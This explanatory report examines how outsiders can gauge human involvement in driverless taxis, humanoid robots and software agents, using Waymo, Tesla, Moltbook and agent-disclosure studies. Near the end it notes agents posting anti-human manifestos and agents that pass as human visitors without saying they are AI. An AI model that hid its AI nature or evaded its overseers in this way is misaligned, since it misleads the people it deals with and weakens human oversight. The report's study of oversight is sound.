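In November 2023 the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. It cited people familiar with Cruise's operations. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. The first figure makes the cars sound much more dependent on staff than the second does.

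Both figures can be true. If a car averages 12 mph in city traffic and each session lasts 30 seconds, a car that gets help 3% of the time would have a session about every 17 minutes, or every 3.3 miles. So the dispute was mostly about whether to divide by time or by distance. The percentage of time would also fall if staff answered the same questions more quickly. Outsiders can't infer Waymo's rate three years later from these figures, because Waymo is a different company with different software.

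Cruise lost its driverless permit over a crash, not over its use of remote staff. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the state's DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The DMV had licensed the cars but was relying on Cruise to show it what they did.

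### The San Francisco power cut

Outsiders can't normally test how a company's driverless taxis perform without its remote staff. A power cut on 20 December 2025 accidentally created a similar test when it hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of the traffic lights.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with the dark lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them, which made the traffic worse. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

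Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. People had to retrieve the car after the remaining stops, which numbered at most 63.

The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it measures only who did the steering. It would include a car that waited four minutes for an agent's permission and then drove across the junction by itself. To find out who made the decision, an outsider would need to know how many of those cars moved only after a person answered, and Waymo did not give that number.

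The figure of 1,593 long stops may also overstate how much the cars needed remote help. Waymo points out that some cars stopped because of ordinary jams or other stationary vehicles, not dark traffic lights. It adds that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed remote help to proceed. This is a fair point, because an answer may arrive just as the traffic ahead clears. The total works out at about two long stops per car over 11 hours, but Waymo has not said how many its cars make on an ordinary Saturday.

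The queue is much better evidence than either number. Waymo acknowledged, against its own interest, that cars didn't move because they were waiting for a person to confirm something, so the cars at those junctions depended on remote staff that evening. On a normal day the same dependence would be almost invisible, because staff would answer within seconds and a passenger would notice only a slightly long pause.

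A small staff can be adequate on average and still fail when many cars need the same help at once. If 400 cars sent a request at the same moment, and 70 agents took 30 seconds over each, the last car would wait about three minutes. The 400 and the 30 seconds are assumptions, and the 70 is the figure from two months later. The Assembly's paper records that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

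Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that the cars in it send fewer requests. These changes should prevent another evening like this one, but they also make the number of requests a worse measure of human involvement. If a staff member marks the district, one decision replaces hundreds of separate confirmations, and the count drops sharply even though a person is still making the judgment.

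### What companies now have to report

The two-minute threshold comes from a rule that the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) announced on 7 November 2024. It requires companies that carry passengers to report "stoppage events", which are stops of 120 seconds or more where the car "cannot proceed" without outside assistance. This suits the commission's aim of finding out when taxis get stuck and inconvenience people, but it is a poor measure of autonomy. If agents answered a hundred questions an hour in five seconds each, the company might have no stoppage events to report. Hiring more agents would improve the figure, much as hiring more order-takers in Manila would have improved Presto's.

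Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly filings, so even these reports are not fully public. It voluntarily released the figures for the power cut, but stated that doing so did not waive the claim for other periods.

California's DMV used to collect reports of "disengagements", when the self-driving software switched off or a test driver took over. Only companies with testing permits had to file these reports, so they did not cover Waymo's commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published on 28 April, announced new reporting rules to replace them. Companies must now report system failures, miles driven and "vehicle immobilizations", and those still testing must also report hard braking.

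The DMV counts a stop as an immobilization only if it happens in an active traffic lane and someone then has to retrieve the car or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A car that an agent frees with advice doesn't count. By this definition, at most 63 of the 1,593 stops during the power cut would be immobilizations, and probably fewer, because some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. An outsider comparing the two agencies' figures for that evening could easily think they referred to different events.

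The new reports must include some useful details, such as how long the car was stuck, what the company tried before a person took over, and whether several of its cars were immobilized at once. Companies must also tell the DMV who their remote assistants are and train them for their tasks. The assistants need a driving licence, though the DMV has confirmed that it can be a foreign one. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

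The DMV defines a remote assistant as someone who gives advice when the vehicle "encounters a situation it cannot manage". Waymo says instead that its cars ask for advice when they "may benefit from more context". The DMV's wording is closer to an admission that the car sometimes needs a person, but none of the new reports includes how often this happens.

Texas adopted rules on licensing and emergency response plans after driverless taxis blocked first responders there, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

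The federal agency NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask it to keep their written descriptions of crashes confidential, so anyone can search the descriptions for mentions of remote staff. This could turn up more cases in which advice went wrong, but it can't show how often that happens, because nearly all requests for help presumably end without a crash.

Markey has proposed going further. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 29 January, would make companies report their mileage and "unplanned stoppages" to NHTSA. In March he promised a second bill that would set standards for remote operators' location, qualifications and latency, and include "robust reporting requirements". Neither appears to have become law. Unless the second bill requires companies to count requests for remote help and the replies,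 the federal data would still not distinguish a car that gets a quick reply every three miles from one that never requests help.

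## What can outsiders establish about Tesla's driverless taxis?

Tesla publishes no fleet figures for its taxi service in Austin, Texas, and marks much of what it tells federal regulators as confidential. But outsiders have learned a good deal from passengers, a student's website and a state vehicle register. By late summer 2026 they had good evidence that most Austin rides had no Tesla employee in the car. They still don't know how often remote staff help.

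### Where Tesla put the supervisors

The service opened in June 2025 with about ten Model Y cars. According to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, a Tesla employee sat in the passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor, and most of the first invitations went to prominent online supporters of the company. Any rider could see the monitor. A month later, Elias Martinez, who hosts the volunteer project FSD Community Tracker, told Fortune (2025) that the service was nowhere near safe enough to run without monitors. He cited a near accident in which a car had driven towards an oncoming train.

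On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that rides without a monitor in the car had begun. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that, according to Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, this applied to "a few" vehicles. A passenger then posted a video showing other cars following the taxis, and the news site Electrek reported on it the same day. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) pointed out that Musk's announcement had been literally true, since the monitors had only moved to a different car. The video couldn't show whether the people in the following cars were able to stop the taxi or were only watching.

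Tesla itself disclosed the most about its remote staff, in a letter of 26 March 2026, after Senator Markey asked. The letter describes remote driving as a last resort, for moving a car out of an awkward spot without waiting for someone to collect it. According to one passage, staff can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less; according to another, only when it is stationary. The software then limits them to 10 mph. Before taking control, they can advise the car, change its path or destination, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, or reboot its systems. They work in Austin and Palo Alto, answer requests from a queue, and do not connect to cars at will.

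Like the other six companies, Tesla did not tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often its remote staff step in. It also did not say whether remote help had contributed to any crash or how many cars each person covers, and it said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Markey's office called the failure to disclose how often staff step in "especially concerning" in Tesla's case because its staff can drive the cars.

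The letter also says that Tesla has run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, when every car had a monitor in it. That description is defensible under the driving levels, which allow a supervised prototype to count as Level 4. It could also be true of most rides, because a monitor who never steps in makes no driving decisions. But Tesla has the records of when monitors stepped in, and passengers saw only their own trips.

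### How Robotaxi Tracker collects rides

Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University, reverse-engineered Tesla's taxi app to track how many cars were available. Electrek reported that he found 32 when Musk had predicted 500. His website, Robotaxi Tracker, now relies mainly on passengers whose phones log their rides automatically, but also uses other volunteers' reports and public information. The site identifies cars by licence plate, so it doesn't count a busy car several times, and anyone can compare its list with state records. It also marks each plate as supervised or unsupervised.

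The tracker has often made Tesla look bad over the months, so it deserves more trust when its data favour the company. In early 2026, Electrek noted that the unsupervised rides Musk had announced in January had disappeared from the tracker. They reappeared in the spring, and by mid-May the tracker listed 39 unsupervised cars, 27 of them in Austin, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026).

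In August 2026, McKanna told The Verge that riders had logged 170 trips in Austin over two weeks, in 54 cars, and that none had a monitor on board. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* repeated the report and added cautions.

Tesla had probably expanded, but part of the increase in the tracker's count came from better counting. A week earlier, the tracker had shown only 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets in Texas and Florida. McKanna explained that some of the site's figures had been lagging, so he had revised their sources and found nearly twice that number in Austin alone. On 18 August, another enthusiast posted about what they called the 94th unsupervised plate. That figure doesn't contradict the 54, because it seems to be a running total, which would include cars that had since stopped working.

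McKanna also interned with Tesla's Robotaxi team that summer. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* considered the news more credible because it did not come from anyone at Tesla, but that reasoning is hard to apply to a count compiled by someone who had just worked there. There is no sign that he altered anything, and riders on Reddit and X described the same change. For more assurance, an outsider could ask him for the ride log and compare a sample of it with passengers' videos.

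### What 170 rides without a monitor can show

Suppose a share *p* of all Austin rides in those two weeks had a monitor, and the 170 logged rides were a random sample of those rides. The chance of seeing no monitors is then (1 − *p*)^170, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.7%. This is called the 95% upper limit because, if the true share had been any higher, a sample of this size would have included at least one monitor more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of observations gives nearly the same answer and is a quick way to check similar claims.

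The calculation treats each ride as independent evidence, but the 170 rides took place in only 54 cars, or about three per car. If Tesla decides car by car whether to use a monitor, the second and third rides in a car add almost no evidence. If it decides each morning for the whole city, the riders collected only 14 observations, one per day.

| How Tesla assigns monitors (assumed) | Independent observations | 95% upper limit |
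|---|---|---|
| Ride by ride | 170 | 1.7% of rides |
| Car by car | 54 | 5.4% of cars |
| Day by day | 14 | 19% of days |

The riders were not a random sample either. Automatic logging prevents users from choosing which trips to report, but they still chose to join. They are probably keener on Tesla than the average passenger and may travel at different times and to different places. For example, 10% of all rides might have monitors, mostly on late-night airport runs that these users seldom take. If that made a monitored ride ten times less likely to be logged than an unmonitored one, only about 1.1% of logged rides would have a monitor, and there would be about a 15% chance that the log contained none. In a random sample of rides, that chance would be about one in 60 million.

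So the log is much better evidence that most rides had no monitor than that at least 98.3% had none. It also covers only two weeks in Austin.

A passenger's report of an empty front seat doesn't rule out a following car, as the January rides showed. By August, following 54 taxis without riders or neighbours noticing would have been difficult, so there were probably few or no following cars, but the count of 170 rides doesn't establish that. The count also provides no evidence about remote staff, because riders would have logged the same 170 rides if someone in Palo Alto had approved a manoeuvre on every trip.

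A video that Electrek reported on 18 August shows how little a passenger can tell about who is controlling the taxi. An Austin taxi with no one behind the wheel approached a row of plastic posts around an extended kerb, crept forward, reversed, crept forward again and then drove through them. Reddit users identified the corner from a building in the frame and found on Google Street View that the posts had stood there since at least February 2024. But they couldn't establish whether software or a remote worker had decided to drive through them. Hesitant software might behave like that, and so might a remote worker using the forward and reverse "nudge" that Tesla's letter describes.

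### The tracker against the Texas register

Texas began publishing an official list on 28 May 2026, when a new state authorisation programme took effect. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* compared the list with the tracker. Tesla had registered 42 vehicles in the state and Waymo 577, while the tracker had found 20 Teslas carrying passengers without a monitor in the previous week. When Tesla launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi, in September, CBT News put the company's registrations at 420. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) and *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) give later figures.

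| Date in 2026 | On the Texas list | What riders saw | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 42 vehicles | 20 carrying passengers unsupervised in a week, in three cities | EVXL |
| Early September | 420, including 45 Cybercabs | Over 100 carrying passengers in Austin | CBT News; Lambert |
| 22 September | 476, including 67 Cybercabs | 8 carrying passengers in Austin in a week; 179 seen at all in 30 days | Lambert |
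| 29 November | 1,107 Cybercabs | 518 of those Cybercabs logged | Hale |

Tesla puts its own cars on the list, and a registered car may be parked in a factory yard, so the list is closer to an upper limit on the size of the fleet. The tracker is closer to a lower limit, because it misses any car that none of its volunteers rode in or noticed.

Lambert treats the fall from over 100 cars to 8 as a fall in the number of working taxis. That may be partly right, but the count also drops when fewer people log rides, even if the taxis keep running. Tesla had invited a crowd of supporters to Austin for the Cybercab launch on 3 September, and Lambert also reports that ride videos dried up after they left.

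The November gap is also less damning than it looks. Tesla had added 285 cars to the list on 26 November, three days before Hale's report, so riders had barely had time to encounter them. Riders had logged up to 63% of the other cars on the list.

Outsiders can roughly check both sources against Tesla's own mileage figures. Tesla announced at the launch event that its fleet had driven over one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That is about 620,000 miles in six weeks, or roughly 100,000 a week. Based on the fleet and mileage figures Waymo gave in February, each of its cars averages about 1,300 miles a week. At that rate, Tesla would have needed nearly 80 cars.

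Tesla's reported mileage fits McKanna's revised figures of 54 cars in Austin and roughly 30 more that he said were running in Dallas and Houston. Under the old count of 28, each car would have had to cover more than 500 miles a day, which is hard to believe. The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because Tesla supplied the mileage and may have included test drives without passengers. A mile also counts as unsupervised even if a remote worker helped the car.

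### What permits show

Tesla certified its taxi software as Level 4 under the Texas programme on 28 May. Like any driving level, Level 4 records what the maker claims and doesn't test whether the claim is true. Nevada was stricter and approved only 10 of the 5,000 taxis Tesla asked for.

In California, Tesla holds a charter permit, the kind limousine firms use, but no permit to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles. Its cars there need a person in the driver's seat, so an outsider can be fairly confident that a Bay Area ride has one without seeing the car. (The state also ruled in December 2025 that the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.) Outsiders can infer much less about the software from the missing permit. A company might choose not to apply because it dislikes the reporting rules or because it knows it would fail, and the public record would be the same in both cases.

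*奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report from June, says Tesla has since cut back its California service by withdrawing 158 Bay Area cars that carried safety staff. This raised the share of Tesla's taxis that ran unsupervised without adding any driverless cars. Someone who followed only that percentage could have mistaken the increase for technical progress.

### Crash reports without the story

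Tesla's reports to the road-safety agency, NHTSA, list 14 crashes from the Austin service up to mid-January 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). That is one crash every 57,000 miles, whereas Tesla's own safety reports suggest an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly lie between one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000 miles, and even the lower of those rates is well above one per 229,000. Differences in what counts as a crash could explain more of it. Two of the Austin reports describe a car backing into something at 1 or 2 mph, and in another the Tesla was stationary when it and a bus collided. Many human drivers would never report a bump at walking pace.

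Tesla's taxis had been in 17 known crashes by April 2026, and 刘 notes that a safety monitor was on board every time. Monitors presumably prevented some other crashes, so the software would probably have done worse alone, but outsiders can't tell from the reports how much worse.

Tesla had all of its written descriptions redacted as confidential business information, and EVXL found them still redacted in late May. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora leave theirs readable. Tesla's descriptions might have shown whether a monitor braked too late or a remote worker was steering. Without them, an outsider can't tell. The speed doesn't rule out remote driving, because a car reversing at 2 mph is within Tesla's limits for it.

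Reports can also change. Tesla first described a July 2025 crash as causing only property damage and later amended the report to say that someone had been taken to hospital. Researchers who use these data should save dated copies.

Tesla defends its secrecy on commercial grounds. According to InsideEVs, when NHTSA asked about the taxi service before its launch, the company marked all its answers confidential and said that publishing them could cause it material harm. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for data on eight reported incidents, under an exemption in US freedom-of-information law that covers trade secrets and commercial information. NHTSA can still read all of this, so the confidentiality mainly limits what the public knows.

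On safety without monitors, Elluswamy told investors in July 2026 that Tesla had driven more than 380,000 robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla hasn't defined "notable". If it means any crash, the arithmetic used for the 170 rides gives an upper limit of about one crash per 127,000 miles. A crash-free record over that distance would therefore be compatible with a crash rate nearly twice that of Tesla's average driver. The same record over Waymo's roughly 220 million miles would be much stronger evidence of safety.

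### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over an older Tesla shows what outsiders can recover when they have the car. In April 2019 a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

The car's computer had stored a detailed record of the moments before the impact, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the record on a chip from the wreck. The chip also showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that it had the data on its servers, and denied deliberately hiding it.

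The plaintiffs used the evidence to argue that the software had detected the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but had neither braked nor warned the driver. Tesla used it to blame the driver, who was speeding, looking for a dropped phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and two-thirds on the driver, and ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and it isn't clear how far the appeal has got.

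Autopilot always required a driver, so the verdict doesn't show whether Tesla's taxis are autonomous. But the recovered record distinguished the car's actions from the driver's, which a video of the crash could not have done. The taxis generate the same kind of records. Tesla told Markey in a letter that it logs every remote action, so a court or regulator could ask for those logs. After this case, it would be unwise to accept a claim that data don't exist until a specialist has examined the vehicle.

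### The Cybercab and the federal inquiry

The Cybercab, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a monitor inside it would have nothing to steer with. This is better evidence that nobody in the car is driving than an empty driver's seat in a Model Y, but it doesn't rule out remote driving. An observer still has to check each vehicle, because some Cybercabs do have controls. The blog post *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) describes three sightings in California of Cybercabs with full driving controls and a person driving.

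On launch day, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla certified the car, not how much remote help the car gets (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Many of the standards assume a human driver, including one that requires a foot control to operate the brakes. NHTSA is rewriting several of them but says the existing rules apply until it finishes.

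Tesla says the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption. An exemption would limit production, as it does for Zoox, which can build no more than 2,500 taxis a year. Zoox made a similar argument in 2022 and dropped it after about two years of dispute with the agency, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

On 10 September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. In *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert (2026) expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that does all the driving itself. If Tesla does, it would be claiming under oath that the car drives itself. Because Tesla could be fined for a false answer, that claim would be stronger evidence than a statement at a launch party,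 even though Tesla would gain from being believed.

Tesla gave its sworn answer by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public can't read it because the published version is a single sentence stating that the entire file is confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that a member of the public petitioned the agency in September, alleging that Tesla's taxis speed past schools and providing three links to videos. On 9 October, the agency responded by starting to evaluate whether to investigate.

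If the allegation is right, the videos may also be evidence about autonomy. Tesla says its remote staff can drive at no more than 10 mph, and school speed limits are normally well above that. By Tesla's account, then, a taxi that broke a school speed limit with nobody in the driver's seat would have been driving itself.

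## Can behaviour alone show whether a robot or software agent is working by itself?

Behaviour can sometimes show that nobody did a task live, as when an account posts two long comments within a thousandth of a second. But it can rarely show that a machine gets no human help at all, because a person can step in at moments the observer doesn't measure, and software can be slow and erratic enough to pass for a person.

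### Signs an observer can use

Someone typing 60 words a minute needs over two minutes to write a 700-character comment. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) reports that an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody typed both live, but a person could have written them earlier and left a script to post them. A slow reply is even less informative, because software may need minutes to work through a hard problem. Reply time also depends on how the provider runs the model. For example, Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster than usual.

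Round-the-clock activity doesn't prove that an agent is working by itself, because people in another time zone may be covering the night shift. Quiet hours don't prove that a person is involved either. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) charted the 20 most active agents on Moltbook and found that none was equally active at all hours. Some posted mostly within a window of two to six hours, perhaps because of their schedules or settings. Software can also be deliberately limited to office hours, which is one reason the three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) doubted that timing could be a primary sign of an autonomous system.

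A hidden workforce can handle only so many tasks at once, so a sudden rush should produce a queue, as it did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. But overloaded computers produce queues too, and a single customer can rarely send enough work to cause one.

Mistakes can suggest whether a person or a machine is doing the work. Air AI's phone agent read out parts of the script that were not meant for the caller, which a human salesperson would be unlikely to do. Most errors are less distinctive, because models learn from human work and repeat human mistakes, and a hidden worker may paste in a chatbot's answer, including its errors.

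One test is to cut a robot's network connection. If the robot keeps working with no connection at all, no distant person is controlling it, but the observer has to be sure that it has no second link, such as a mobile-phone modem, and that it isn't replaying a recorded routine. If the robot stops, it may have lost a remote operator or only a remote computer. The test hardly works on most software agents, because they run in data centres and cutting the connection only disconnects the customer.

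### The bartending robots

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks, danced and talked with guests at an event near Los Angeles. According to people familiar with the matter cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), employees elsewhere oversaw many of the conversations and other interactions. The robots walked without outside control, so an honest description would have treated walking and talking separately.

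Guests at Tesla's demonstration found out that humans were helping the robots by asking, not from the way the robots moved. When someone who had posted a video from the bar was asked how they knew a human was helping, they answered "I asked" (Deseret News, 2024). Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* quotes one robot's reply to a guest: "Today, I am assisted by a human. I’m not yet fully autonomous." The article also reports that the news site Electrek had spotted an employee with a signalling device near each robot. The robot's reply was good evidence because it made the demonstration less impressive, whereas guests would have learned very little if the robot had denied having an operator.

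A later accident shows how hard it is to interpret a robot's mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported in December that one of Tesla's Optimus robots had fallen over at a demonstration. In the video, the robot lifts its hands to its head as it topples, and many viewers thought it was copying a remote operator pulling off a headset. They may have been right, but Tesla has trained its robots with workers who wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets, so the software could conceivably have learned the gesture from them.

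A robot's movements will probably become a weaker clue to whether it is working by itself as makers collect more training data from people steering robots. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. If the training works, the robot will later pour like him without anyone steering it.

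### Robots for the home

1X, a US company, sells a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and tells buyers that its staff may operate the robot remotely. According to the news site OODA Loop, a 1X expert can help at scheduled times with tasks that NEO cannot yet do alone. 1X planned to begin deliveries at the end of 2026, but it has not specified which functions will work without a person at that point.

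Buyers of NEO, 1X's humanoid robot, know that remote operators exist but not how much they will do. In a press release, 1X says that NEO can "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios". Crowe had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish, which for laundry would include emptying pockets and putting the clothes away (*Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, 2025). Merritt still described NEO as needing help in February 2026 (*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

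Owners of 1X's NEO home robot will be able to find out more than visitors to a demonstration. 1X says that its operators need the owner's approval, see blurred images of people and must stay out of areas the owner has marked, according to the Particle.news summary *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. An owner could refuse all remote help for a week and write down which chores NEO completed. This would be a better test than unplugging the router, which might also cut NEO off from computers it needs, but it depends on 1X's software blocking operators when the owner refuses help.

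Some makers advertise that a person operates their robots. In October 2026, Honda gave a live demonstration of an "avatar" robot that a person controls remotely with help from AI (Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026)). The Chinese state-owned arms maker NORINCO promotes real-time human control as a feature of its Fuxi humanoid, which it designed for patrols and hazardous areas (People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026)). These companies have no reason to hide the operator, because they are selling a way to keep people out of danger or let them work at a distance.

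Promotional videos often don't show whether a robot is working by itself. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the little-known website Token Runner, checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five had no such label. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X. No video indicated when a person was steering. The sample is small and, as the site points out, a label is only the maker's claim.

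### What an unedited video proves

An unedited video is good evidence that a robot made a particular series of movements once, in the place shown. It rules out splicing together the successful parts of several attempts, a common trick in product films. If a clock is visible throughout, viewers can also check whether anyone has sped up the footage.

A video of a robot working in a kitchen can't show who was in control, since an operator could be in the next room, out of shot. It also can't show how many earlier attempts failed, or whether engineers had programmed the route for that kitchen. The maker could address some of these doubts by letting a stranger choose the task and move the furniture after filming starts. That would make a fixed routine unlikely, but a remote operator would cope with the changes easily, perhaps better than the software.

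### Posting times on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook, a site meant only for AI agents, discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. However, a security hole let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to try to identify which agents people were directing.

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a regular schedule. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at steady intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make the intervals less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours.

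The data covered 14 days, 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts. Only 9,838 agents had posted the five times Li required.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Share of the 9,838 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The method can easily misclassify software as a person, because an agent may run on schedule but decide not to post. If it posts at each check with independent probability *q*, its coefficient is √(1 − *q*). An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71 and counts as mixed, even though no person has intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

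Interruptions distort the score even more. Moltbook went offline during the study for about 44 hours, according to Li, though the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Suppose an agent has nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44. Its average gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, so it scores 1.5 and counts as human-influenced. Li reports discarding gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown.

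Lewis lists other innocent causes of irregular posting, such as a reply to a mention or a shut laptop, and concludes that regular timing can prove that an account is automated, while irregular timing only suggests a person. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports this. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of the study, 99 had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, which Li left out.

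Li had no accounts known to be directed by humans against which to check the method, and relied mainly on the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that the irregular agents returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. Elsewhere in the paper, Li describes scheduled agents as returning before people did. Li counts both of these conflicting accounts as support, so the shutdown does little to validate the method. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

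Li's main finding was that none of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. Since 15.3% of agents counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The posting times are therefore weak evidence that people were behind the viral posts. People may well have been behind them, but the better evidence is that another researcher traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist.

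Even a reliable timing test would show only that posting was automatic. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments Li collected in the first part of the study, almost all on one day, and Li attributes them to one person running scripts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people also write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent may write every word itself while promoting a cryptocurrency its owner chose. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which uses Li's measure to study online markets, more cautiously calls regular timing "automation-consistent".

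### What companies publish about their agents

Outsiders can also use public documents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the most systematic attempt to collect them, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools for automating office work. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%).

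The companies had published a fair amount about what the user controls:

- Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could act without supervision.
- Ten showed the user a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six a summary of the reasoning.
- Some asked for approval before risky steps. Programming agents typically asked before editing files or running commands, and several browser agents before payments or logins.

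Staufer and colleagues used this sort of information to place the agents on Feng's five-level scale of user involvement. They placed browser agents near the top, where users are least involved, because users had little chance to step in once a task had started.

The researchers found much less information about safety and identification. Of 240 entries on safety, testing and social impact, 135 were empty, and 23 agents had no information on third-party testing. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented policy of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six used browser identifiers resembling Chrome's, so websites might treat them as human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. Such a signature proves which service sent the request, but not whether a person was directing it.

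The Index relies on what companies disclose, and the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. The findings on autonomy include no figures for suppliers' own staff.

### What only the provider can measure

Anthropic has much better data on Claude Code, its programming agent, because it can follow whole sessions. It measures a turn from when the agent starts work until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen above 45 minutes. Users interrupted fewer than a tenth of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

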